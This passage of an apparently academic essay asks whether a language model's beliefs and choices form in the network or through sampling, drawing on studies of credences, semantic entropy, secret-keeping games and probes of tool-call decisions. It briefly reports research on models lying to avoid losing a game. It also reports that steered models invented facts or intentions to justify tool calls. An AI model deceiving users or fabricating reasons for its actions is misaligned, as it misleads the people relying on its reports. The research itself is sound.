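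They also answer Harnad. A network has never met a cat, but cats caused people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the network. Representation doesn't always need direct causation either. A barometer represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. And a network that only predicts words may predict them better by representing what they are about, as when the text is a physics textbook. These replies are strong against the claim that text can't connect a system to the world. They don't show that the states mean anything to the system itself, but Keshet gives no way to test whether they do.

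Dispositions to act are harder to establish. Goldstein and Levinstein count writing text as acting, and point to coding agents, programs in which a model breaks a goal into parts, writes and tests code, and changes its plan when something fails. But users set the goals, each session starts from nothing, and training may have left a patchwork of tendencies without a unified set of aims. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each session contains a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation. They think both replies need more research.

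They treat representation mainly as a question about the network, and dispositions to act mainly as a question about the chatbot, which developers build by sampling from the network. If so, the draw matters only to the second question, as one more source of instability. A customer-service system that escalates a case in one run out of five and looks up the order in most of the others has a disposition only in a statistical sense.

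### Chance before judgement and after it

Dennett's 1978 chapter *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* offers people who believe in undetermined choice a model of decisions in which chance has a useful role. When someone faces an important decision, a "consideration-generator", whose output is partly random, brings relevant points to mind. The person then dismisses some, weighs the rest and decides.

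His example is Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and at Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and on balance they favour Swarthmore, so she accepts that job. A seventh, which occurs to her afterwards, would have tipped the decision to Chicago. Nobody could have predicted which considerations would occur to her, but either decision would have made sense given the ones that did.

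Dennett insists that chance must come before deliberation. He thinks it would be "insane" to want a coin toss after deliberation has identified the best course. He accepts chance late in the process only when it makes no difference which option is chosen, as when a shopper reaches for one of several hundred identical cans of tomato soup.

A language model produces each token in the order that Dennett rejects. The network does all its weighing in the forward pass, and then a random number determines the token. Often this is harmless, as with the soup cans, such as when a reply can continue equally well with "Queens, New York" or "New York City". But if the customer-service system denies a request when its network gave denial a probability of only 0.02, the random number has overridden the weighing.

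A chain of thought can restore Dennett's order, because later forward passes process the steps that the sampler has already picked. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle, and the order record shows that the warranty expired last week. In 30% of runs the model's written reasoning mentions this, and the network then gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95. In the other 70% the reasoning misses it, and the network gives "refuse" only 0.05. The system refuses in

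$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.32$$

of all runs. A network that answered at once and gave "refuse" 0.32 would refuse equally often. But in that system the last draw would go against the network's preferred answer in about one run in three, and in the system that reasons first, in one run in twenty. Most of the chance now lies in which considerations come up, as it did for Jones.

The numbers are invented, and the comparison holds only if the written steps really guide the answer. Majority voting over several chains doesn't fit Dennett's model either, because the program counts answers without weighing them, a complaint Keshet also makes. The complaint has less force within a single chain, because the network that helped produce a step also takes it as input and can correct or abandon it.

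Dennett thinks his model explains why people feel that their decisions are their own. A schoolchild who finds a geometry proof has created something, unlike someone doing long division, because inventing means selecting intelligently among candidates produced by chance. He also found it "embarrassing" that the model doesn't need real indeterminism, because an ordinary computer's random number generator would serve just as well. On this account, a language model's pseudorandom numbers are good enough for the first stage, generating candidates. Keshet uses Searle and Harnad to answer whether the network's weighing can count as the second stage, selecting among them.

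## Are the network's probabilities its beliefs?

It is easier to argue that a network weighs reasons if it has beliefs, and its probabilities seem the obvious place to look for them. If someone asks for the capital of France and the network gives the token "Paris" a probability of 0.7, one might say that it believes, to degree 0.7, that Paris is the capital. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. On a common account, a person with a credence of 0.7 in a claim would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true.

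The network's probabilities are about which token comes next in a text, whereas a credence is about whether something is true. The log-loss argument makes it more tempting to treat these probabilities as credences, because a network does best in pretraining by giving its real probabilities.

### What goes into a token probability

How often people write something doesn't match how often it is true. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend (2025) use this case in *Express Your Doubts* to argue that token probabilities are a poor guide to the probabilities of events.

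Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A network that continues ordinary text should give "heads" a probability that matches how often people write the word there, and models tend to favour "heads" even for a fair coin. A network that has to predict the toss should put all its probability on heads, because always answering heads is right 60% of the time, while answering heads in a random 60% of runs is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A probability of 1 for the token "heads" is therefore compatible with a credence of 0.6 that the coin will land heads. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state the probability in its reply.

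Wording is another ingredient. Suppose the network has only four possible replies to the question about France, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.28 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.24 |
| "France's capital is Paris" | 0.18 |
| "Lyon" | 0.30 |

The probabilities of the replies that name Paris add up to 0.70, but no single token has that probability. The most probable first token is "Lyon", so greedy decoding gives the wrong answer even though 70% of draws at temperature 1 would give the right one.

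Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*, with "computer" and "PC" as their example. It matters in multiple-choice tests, where a program often compares only the listed answers. Here "Lyon" would beat "Paris" by 0.30 to 0.28. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the split is harmless if the total probability of all unlisted replies is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers. In the example the unlisted replies have 0.42 and the gap is 0.02, so the condition fails. If "Paris" had 0.60, "Lyon" 0.10 and everything else 0.30, the gap would be 0.50 and no regrouping could change the winner.

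### The same network at three temperatures

Researchers often estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If 95 of 100 runs name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, they infer that the model is about 95% confident. Keeling and Street (2024) object in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that this figure depends on the sampler's settings.

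If a network gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first answer comes up in 84% of runs at temperature 0.5 and 60% at temperature 2. Nothing inside the network differs between the three cases. If the network has a credence, it presumably lies in the weights and what they compute from the question, so changing the temperature can't change it. Top-p and top-k raise the same problem, since a small enough $p$ makes almost any model look certain.

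Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1 without trimming is the one setting that isn't arbitrary, because training normally uses it. That is reasonable for a network fresh from pretraining, but less clear for one that has been through reinforcement learning, where the trainers may have drawn replies at another temperature and so shaped the weights to suit it. Even at the right setting, Keeling and Street find no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should track a credence.

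### Coherence norms

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think that token probabilities can yield credences, but that only some networks have beliefs. They take a belief to be a state that is correct when it is true. Falsely believing you are the head chef of a French restaurant is a mistake, but imagining it isn't. They think the states inside a network that has only been pretrained have a different standard, because their function is to help predict text. A false picture of the world would serve that function well if it predicted the text better.

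They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, as can a camera that connects the network to its surroundings, or training text selected for being true. The norms of rationality therefore don't apply to a pretrained network, just as they don't apply to a toaster, but they do apply to a network tuned for truthfulness, which can meet or violate them.

To find the credence of such a network in a claim $p$, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether $p$ is the case and compute

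$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that dissent. If assent has 0.56, dissent has 0.24 and the remaining 0.20 goes to evasive replies, the credence is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. Adding up the phrasings solves the problem in the Paris table, and the division removes the evasions.

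Coherence norms are rules about how beliefs should fit together. One requires that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues defend it with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a believer has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. The believer's error is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

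| Credences (claim, negation) | Error if the claim is true | Error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in this way, and a coherent set has no such alternative. So anything that aims at the truth ought to be coherent. The formula for $cr(p)$ doesn't require coherence, so a network can have credences by Hofweber and colleagues' standard and still be incoherent.

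Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it. Replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim, and they see no principled reason to count "yes" and ignore these. They also don't see how to merge a probability of 0.70 for "yes" and 0.12 for "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out deliberately. They analyze "I am quite sure that p" as a plain assertion of p and a comment on the speaker's confidence. Whether that comment matches the credence is a separate question. The analysis works less well for "perhaps", which contains no plain assertion.

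Rewording the question is a harder problem. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, yet a network can give "yes" a different probability after each, and there is no reason to base a formula for its confidence on one wording rather than the other. Keeling and Street conclude that scientists who attribute confidence to models mean it literally, and that models may well have credences (degrees of belief), though the evidence is inconclusive. They also think the usual methods of measuring credences might miss any that exist.

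In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the incoherence in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They asked the network whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. For each question, they took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token and rescaled them to add up to 1, a simplified version of Hofweber and colleagues' formula. Over 480 pairs of questions, the sum of the two "yes" probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the network rejected both the statement and its negation.

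When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, it missed by 0.122 on average. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, missed by 0.064. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison in which GPT-5 followed the rule almost perfectly, so not all models fail this way.

The result counts against taking the first token's probability as *the* strength of a belief, since the same network gives a much more coherent number when it can write one down. It doesn't show that Qwen is irrational, even on Hofweber and colleagues' account. A network tuned for truthfulness first learned from a great deal of text that contradicts itself, and its incoherent answers may reproduce that text faithfully.

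### Pooling answers by meaning

Another approach is to draw many answers and group them by what they mean. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1. A second language model judged whether each answer implied the other, and answers that implied each other formed a cluster. If $P(c)$ is the share of probability in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

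$$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

In the Paris table, the entropy over the four separate replies is 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options. Grouping the replies into two meanings lowers the entropy to 0.61. If every reply meant Paris, the entropy over meanings would be 0, however many phrasings there were.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. When they asked a model about the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.691. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen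 right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of ten identical wrong answers, which have an entropy of 0 and so look reliable. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and it scored only 0.58. Probes on the network's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy, because it was computed from five answers per question at temperature 0.7, and probes need labelled training examples.

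A trained refusal also looks like certainty. According to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), a model that reliably answers "I don't know" has the same low entropy as one that reliably gives the right answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) finds that entropy and probes complement each other, but only for short answers from models with three to eight billion weights.

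These failures matter more for detecting errors than for measuring belief. A person who is sure that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon has a strong but false belief, and would give the same wrong answer every time. If a model held a misconception, we would likewise expect its answers to have low semantic entropy.

*HACK* (2025) reports that, on Mistral models, even more wrong answers counted as certain at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1. This raises Keeling and Street's objection again, since a belief shouldn't become firmer because somebody changed the sampler. Farquhar and colleagues also trimmed the distribution with top-p and top-k before drawing, although they report that sampling details made little difference to their results.

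The probes' success on TruthfulQA suggests that the network's activity carries information about correctness that its answers don't express. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes on a network's activity to predict semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among its possible answers. To the extent that this works, the network already represents that spread, and the draws only make it visible.

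### One hidden number per case

Each of these methods is meant to infer a credence from one kind of output. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask instead whether an observer could use a single number to predict many different kinds of answers about the same case. They start from interpretationism but leave open whether that theory is right.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

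- In records from a US health survey, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In transcripts of the game Werewolf, in which some players have a secret role, it was whether a given player was a werewolf.
- In descriptions of social science experiments, it was whether one group of participants had scored higher than another.

For every case, the model answered sixteen prompts at temperature 1. One asked for a probability as a number, two asked for a choice among five graded options, and the other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for the disease. Twelve of these thirteen formed matched sets of three. One prompt might say to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, another that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, and a third might offer a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill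 and loses one otherwise. For anyone indifferent to risk, these are the same decision, because the bet is worth taking when $4p > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.2$, where $p$ is the probability of disease.

Smolin and Wilder then assume that each case has a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The probability the model states should scatter around $z$, and the probability $P$ that it says yes to a decision should follow

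$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \ln \frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the prompt, and $z$ depends on the case. Because $\beta$ is positive, a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. This restriction matters because a number that could affect the answers in any way could be made to fit any behaviour.

They estimated the constants from most of the cases. For each remaining case, they worked out $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, for example predicting all thirteen decisions from the three probability judgements, or the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5.

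For capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores broadly followed general capability across the nine models, with weaker models scoring much lower. A small model's decisions rose only weakly and noisily with $z$, while a strong model behaved almost as if it had a fixed cut-off. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

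In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a type of prompt, or a whole domain, that they had left out of the estimates. The strongest models remained highly predictable, but the weaker ones became much less so. Weaker models also often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for the equivalent decision worded differently. This inconsistency largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined, which supports Wagner and Abend's advice to ask the model for its probability.

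The study covers one-off decisions about a question with two possible answers. It kept only the cases in which all sixteen replies fitted the required format, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. A more basic worry is that a hospital's risk calculator would pass the kidney test. It could compute a score from the patient's age and blood pressure and compare it with whatever threshold the prompt implied. Its decisions would be perfectly coherent, but hardly anyone would say that it had beliefs. The calculator couldn't judge a game of Werewolf, so the range of the strong models' success is some evidence that they have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

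### Do runs that share their reasoning share a belief?

The sixteen prompts asked the model to reason before answering, so each answer followed its own sampled chain of thought. If one number predicts all sixteen answers, it must come largely from the weights and the case, which all the runs share. Smolin and Wilder's next experiment measured how much the sampled reasoning adds.

The experiment used 30 cases from each domain and two models of middling size or age, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, the model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about the unknown, without having to give a number. Five new runs then continued from the end of each passage and asked for a probability, giving 750 stated probabilities per model and domain.

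Suppose the model wrote only two passages, and the first led to answers of 0.2 and 0.4 and the second to answers of 0.4 and 0.6. The four answers have an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.02. The averages for the two passages are 0.3 and 0.5, and the variance of those averages is 0.01. So half of the variation comes from which passage the model wrote, and half arises afterwards. In the experiment, the passage also typically explained about half of the variation within a case.

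The final draw of a number doesn't account for all of the other half. The prompt that asked for the probability also told the model to reason first, so each of the five runs could add its own reasoning to the shared passage. The figure also describes only the variation within one case, not how large that variation is compared with the difference between a patient who is probably healthy and one who is probably ill.

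In a larger version, the models wrote 20 passages per case and answered all sixteen prompts after each one. Smolin and Wilder predicted one group of answers from the other group, taken either from the same passage or from a different passage about the same case. Answers from a different passage were still somewhat predictive, which suggests that runs of one model tend to start from similar beliefs. Answers from the same passage were generally more predictive, sometimes by a wide margin. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it can be useful to distinguish what an instance believes from what the model believes.

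### A prior that comes from the procedure

Repeated sampling can also produce an apparent belief that nobody holds. Psychologists use a technique to discover a person's prior, which is what the person assumes before seeing any evidence. The person makes an estimate from some data, a program generates new data from that estimate, and the cycle repeats. If each estimate is a random draw from the person's updated beliefs, the procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, and the distribution of estimates eventually matches the prior.

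When other researchers applied this method to language models and coins, the estimates clustered at 0% and 100% heads, as if the models assumed that coins always land on the same side. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a different explanation. The program tells the model that 7 of 10 flips came up heads and asks how many heads to expect in 100. Suppose the model always answers with the observed percentage, in this case 70. The program then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and might get 9 heads. The model answers 90, the program flips a 90% coin, and so on.

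The count changes randomly until it reaches 0 or 10 and then stays there, because a coin that never lands heads keeps giving 0 heads and one that always does keeps giving 10. On average, the count doesn't change from one round to the next, so a process that starts at 7 ends at 10 in 70% of cases and at 0 in the other 30%. The procedure produces the two peaks, and Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

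Their test is to change the starting count. If the final distribution changes too, the model is not drawing from its beliefs. They ran it on six models at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini followed the wandering-count formula closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from any start, and Llama 3.1 70B settled towards the low end.

GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so never got stuck there. This shows a limit of the test, since the procedure itself can also produce a stable result. In a second task, estimating how long a man of a given age will live, every model reached much the same distribution from any starting point. The experiment covered only two tasks and models from 2024, but it shows that the same model can answer almost deterministically on one question and not on another.

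A model can be nearly deterministic at temperature 1 because the network may give one answer almost all the probability. That probability is not a credence. Suppose a model is asked to predict how many heads will come up in 100 flips of a coin known to land heads 70% of the time. The chance of exactly 70 is only about 9%, so a network that gives "70" a probability of 0.99 is giving the best single reply, as Wagner and Abend's predictor does with "heads". Someone who drew a hundred answers and measured their agreement would mistake this for near-certainty that the coin will land heads exactly 70 times.

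### What the three views make of the evidence

Someone who thinks that only the network has beliefs can cite the hidden number as support, since separate runs with separate draws agree because they share a network. On this view, a drawn passage is just more input, like a new blood test, so its effect is unsurprising. Cui and Yu's false prior becomes a reason not to treat the loop's behaviour as the network's opinion. Li and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain. If the network's own distribution were the belief, the first token's probabilities should express it most directly, but in Qwen they were less coherent than the numbers the model wrote. A defender would have to place the belief in the network's internal activity instead of its output.

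The branching experiment is the best evidence so far for the view that the network and the draw think together. The text already written in a run changes the statements and decisions that follow, consistently enough to improve predictions across different kinds of question. However, the researchers replayed each passage to the network as text, much as Beckmann and Butlin loaded a ready-made conversation, so the experiment shows that the reasoning matters but not that the draw does.

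None of this refutes Keshet's view, because his argument never relied on incoherence. He can say that a risk calculator is coherent too and that people supply the meaning of its score. Other critics have argued that models lack beliefs because they give contradictory answers, and that argument is now weaker for the most capable models. No behavioural result seems able to change Keshet's view, since he accepts that attributing beliefs can help predict a system.

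The other two views make different predictions. Researchers could test them by giving one model Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts twice, once reading the probabilities directly after the prompt and once letting the model reason first. If the same hidden number predicted both sets of answers equally well, the belief would exist before any draw, and the reasoning would only express it. If the answers were coherent only after reasoning, the belief would have formed in the loop. The evidence slightly favours the loop, because Li and colleagues switched reasoning off and found incoherence, while Smolin and Wilder's models reasoned and were mostly coherent. But the two studies used different models, questions and measures.

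Another experiment could test whether a loop needs a sampler to form beliefs. *Stream of Belief* (2026) describes a loop in which nothing picks a token. At each step, the program feeds back a blend of the whole next-token distribution,

$$e = \sum_{v} p(v)\, E[v]$$

where $E[v]$ is the vector with which token $v$ normally enters the network. If "Paris" has 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, the next pass receives 0.7 of one vector plus 0.3 of the other. If a model that reasoned in such blends gave answers as coherent as those of the same model with ordinary draws, its beliefs would depend on the loop but not on the sampler. If coherence appeared only when the sampler picked definite tokens, the picking would have a real claim to be part of what believes. Repeating the test with greedy decoding would then show whether the picking has to be random.

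## Is a choice made before the draw or by it?

If a belief can form during a run, so can a choice, and it matters when the choice forms. The network might settle on an option during a forward pass, so that sampling only puts that option into text. Or several options might stay open until the sampler picks one. The game of twenty questions is a simple way to tell these two cases apart.

### Twenty questions

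*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After some questions the person gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, perhaps a penguin. The person then asks for that last reply again, using a button many chat programs have, which runs the network on the same context with new random numbers. This time the chatbot may name a dolphin, which also fits every answer.

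Someone who had really thought of a penguin couldn't honestly do this. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never picks an object. It makes up each answer on the spot to fit the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, compares it with a "surprise version" that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, the players secretly agree not to pick anything, and each gives any answer that fits the previous ones.

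The argument works because the context before the reveal is the same in both runs. The network's activity is therefore the same too, apart from rounding, so the difference between the penguin run and the dolphin run must come from the draw. The network could still have given the penguin a probability of 0.7 both times, with the sampler occasionally drawing something else. Getting a different object on the second try shows that the run wasn't committed to the penguin before the draw, but it doesn't show that the network gave every object the same probability.

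*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, can make a secret choice. Each model was shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. As a control, the context in other games stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models then gave number 8 about 99.9% of the answer probability. So the answers in the first game were spread out because the models had no secret choice to remember, not because they remember secrets poorly.

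In a further version, the sampler picked an option and the program put that pick into the context. The models' later answers followed it in about 99% of the branches. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a draw can make a choice, because the network's state before the draw was the same in every run. The models also gave reasons for the option picked, but those reasons can't have caused the pick, since other runs with the same state went the other way.

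### A fixed answer without a choice

With greedy decoding, the model reveals the same object every time it is asked again, unless rounding changes the order of two nearly tied tokens. Greedy decoding only fixes the answer to a given context, and each new question changes the context, so the repeated answer doesn't show that the model chose the object at the start.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this by setting the model's temperature to 0, except for some reasoning models whose providers don't allow it. The model had to secretly pick one of ten numbers or ten named things. After every question, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which target the model had picked. GPT-4o changed its answer on about 43% of the turns with numbers and 23% with named things, and it changed at least once in every game.

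Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov objects that the extra question is new text, so the answer shows what the network favours after reading the question, not what it had settled on before. He found similar drift when he repeated the procedure with no secret in the context, and almost none when the context contained one. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the main finding that a deterministic system can name a different secret after every question.

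Training can make a model's favourite number steadier. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model, penalising it whenever its distribution over the ten numbers moved away from its distribution at the first check. The share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%.

In a different test, described in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, each in a separate conversation, 200 times for each number. If a player picks 3 in 20% of games and 7 in 80%, honest answers would be "yes" in 20% of the conversations that ask about 3 and 80% of those that ask about 7. The shares of honest "yes" answers for all ten numbers must therefore add up to 1.

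For eleven of the models, the total was 0.05 or less. These models nearly always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about. Each "no" is sensible on its own, since a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, but together the answers rule out every number the model could have been thinking of.

One version of GPT-4o came close to 1. The table shows how often it said yes to the three numbers it accepted most.

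| Temperature | "Is it 6?" | "Is it 7?" | "Is it 8?" | Total for all ten numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60.5% | 12.5% | 1.085 |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.985 |

At the lower temperature, the model passes the test almost perfectly because it says yes to 7 in nearly every conversation. It doesn't need to remember a number to do this, since its weights lead it to favour 7 each time. The pattern persists at every setting, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the problem isn't in the decoding. That is fair, but the sum can't distinguish a remembered choice from a recomputed preference.

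Someone who says "seven" whenever anyone asks for a number has, in a sense, already chosen. In the same sense, a model's weights and context can fix a choice before any draw, but that choice is the same for every run with that context. A choice specific to one run requires a draw and some record of its result, because nothing else distinguishes runs that share the same weights and context.

### Keeping a secret between turns

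In hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows where each guessed letter occurs in it. Suppose the board reads "_ a _ e" and the player guesses V. The host must fill in the third letter if the word is "cave" and say there is no V if it is "game". A network that hosts the game and sees only the public conversation gives its possible answers the same probabilities whichever word was picked. If it denies the V 60% of the time, it contradicts the picked word in 60% of the games where that word was "cave" and in 40% of those where it was "game".

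Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an agent restricted to the public conversation can't both leave the secret word undetermined by that conversation and stay consistent with one choice. The proof assumes a host that could have picked either of two words after the same conversation. A network that always played "jazz" could work out the word again at every turn without contradicting itself, and it would meet the paper's definition of consistency, which requires only some fixed secret. So the theorem rules out keeping a choice that varies from run to run.

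Models that write a chain of thought do pick a word there, but standard chat software deletes the reasoning between turns, so the choice is lost. Baldelli and colleagues tested what happens when the program keeps something between turns. Each model hosted 50 games at temperature 0.3. After four turns the program copied the conversation several times. In one copy it asked for the secret word, and in the others it asked about each of five words that fitted the board. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest.

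| What the network sees besides the public conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Four commercial-style memory systems, which store and retrieve what was already in the conversation, did no better than using none. In a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, the private note helped three of the models but raised Qwen3 32B's score only from 12% to 18%.

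Shanahan and colleagues had suggested this remedy in a footnote, along with the stranger one of writing the object into the visible conversation in code. *Lying to Win* (2026) uses twenty questions to test whether models lie to avoid losing, and it has the model record its selected object in a field at every turn. Without that record, it would be hard to say that a model had lied about its object, because it might not have chosen one.

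### Choices that form before the text

In these games, the pick is arbitrary because no option is better than another. When the context favours one option, the network can settle on it well before the sampler draws it. In Anthropic's 2025 study of the carrot poem, researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit" at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The plan therefore helped determine the words leading up to the rhyme.

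A plan like this exists before the draws that carry it out, but every run that reaches that line break has the same one. It is a preference of the network in that context. The sampler can still disrupt it, because an unlikely word drawn mid-line changes the input to the next pass.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early choices in models that reason before they act. The models had to choose whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a weather service. The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, including some that the available tools couldn't handle. They trained probes on the network's activity just before the first token of reasoning.

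The probes predicted the eventual action with a score above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The score dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early prediction matched their prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

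A good score doesn't prove that the network had decided. Some requests may come with no tools, and a probe could predict the action from that alone. The researchers therefore changed the network's activity to see whether the action changed too. They subtracted the average activity before other replies from the average before tool calls. While the model was running, they added a multiple of this difference to push it toward a tool call, or subtracted it to push it away from one. The table shows how many of 100 cases switched at the strongest setting.

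| Model | Test | Switched to calling a tool | Switched to not calling one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 62 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 53 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 21 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 79 | 58 |

According to the paper's abstract, the share of cases that switched ranged from 7% to 79% across models and tests. For comparison, the researchers pushed along an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task with activity of similar size, and no case switched. So the original direction is specifically related to calling tools.

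The written reasoning often supported the choice that steering favored. In one case the user said "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen explained that it couldn't play songs when unsteered, but when steered it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the differences between the steered and unsteered replies. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases where steering had switched Qwen to calling a tool, and in 53 of these they found that it had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

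The experiment shows that the direction influences the action, but not that the state before the first token had already fixed it. The researchers took the direction from activity before the reasoning began, but they kept steering the network while it wrote every reasoning token. Qwen also switched less often when it answered without reasoning, for example in 29 cases instead of 62 on When2Call. If the choice were complete before the reasoning, we would hardly expect the reasoning to double the effect.

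No probe at that position could distinguish one run of a prompt from another, because no token of the reply has been drawn yet and the model's state is the same in every run. For the baby Shark request, the probe's reading was 0.16 in favour of a tool call. If one run in six called the tool, no probe of that state could predict which one. Running each prompt many times would show whether the reading matches the share of runs that call the tool. If it does, the probe measures a tendency, and the draws determine whether a particular run calls the tool.

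### The next word or the final answer

Another problem is that a probe placed inside a chain of thought may find the answer only because the model is about to write it. Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a boat, and writes "It could be Mira, but she was away, so it is Tom". Just before "Tom" appears, the network's activity must contain whatever it takes to write that name, so a probe looking for the final answer will find Tom there even if the network has no separate record of a decision.

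Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate the two possibilities by looking at the point just before a wrong candidate is named ("Mira" in the example). They kept only chains that mention a wrong candidate before the right one and end in the correct answer. They trained one probe at that point to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. They don't discuss the tool-calling study, but the caution applies to it wherever a probe is placed close to the words that state the decision.

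For Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles that the researchers wrote for the purpose, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer 22.1%. Guessing would score 23.4% and 18.6%. The rates differ because the next name is always a wrong candidate, which leaves one option fewer. The gap between the two probes, after subtracting what guessing would achieve, is

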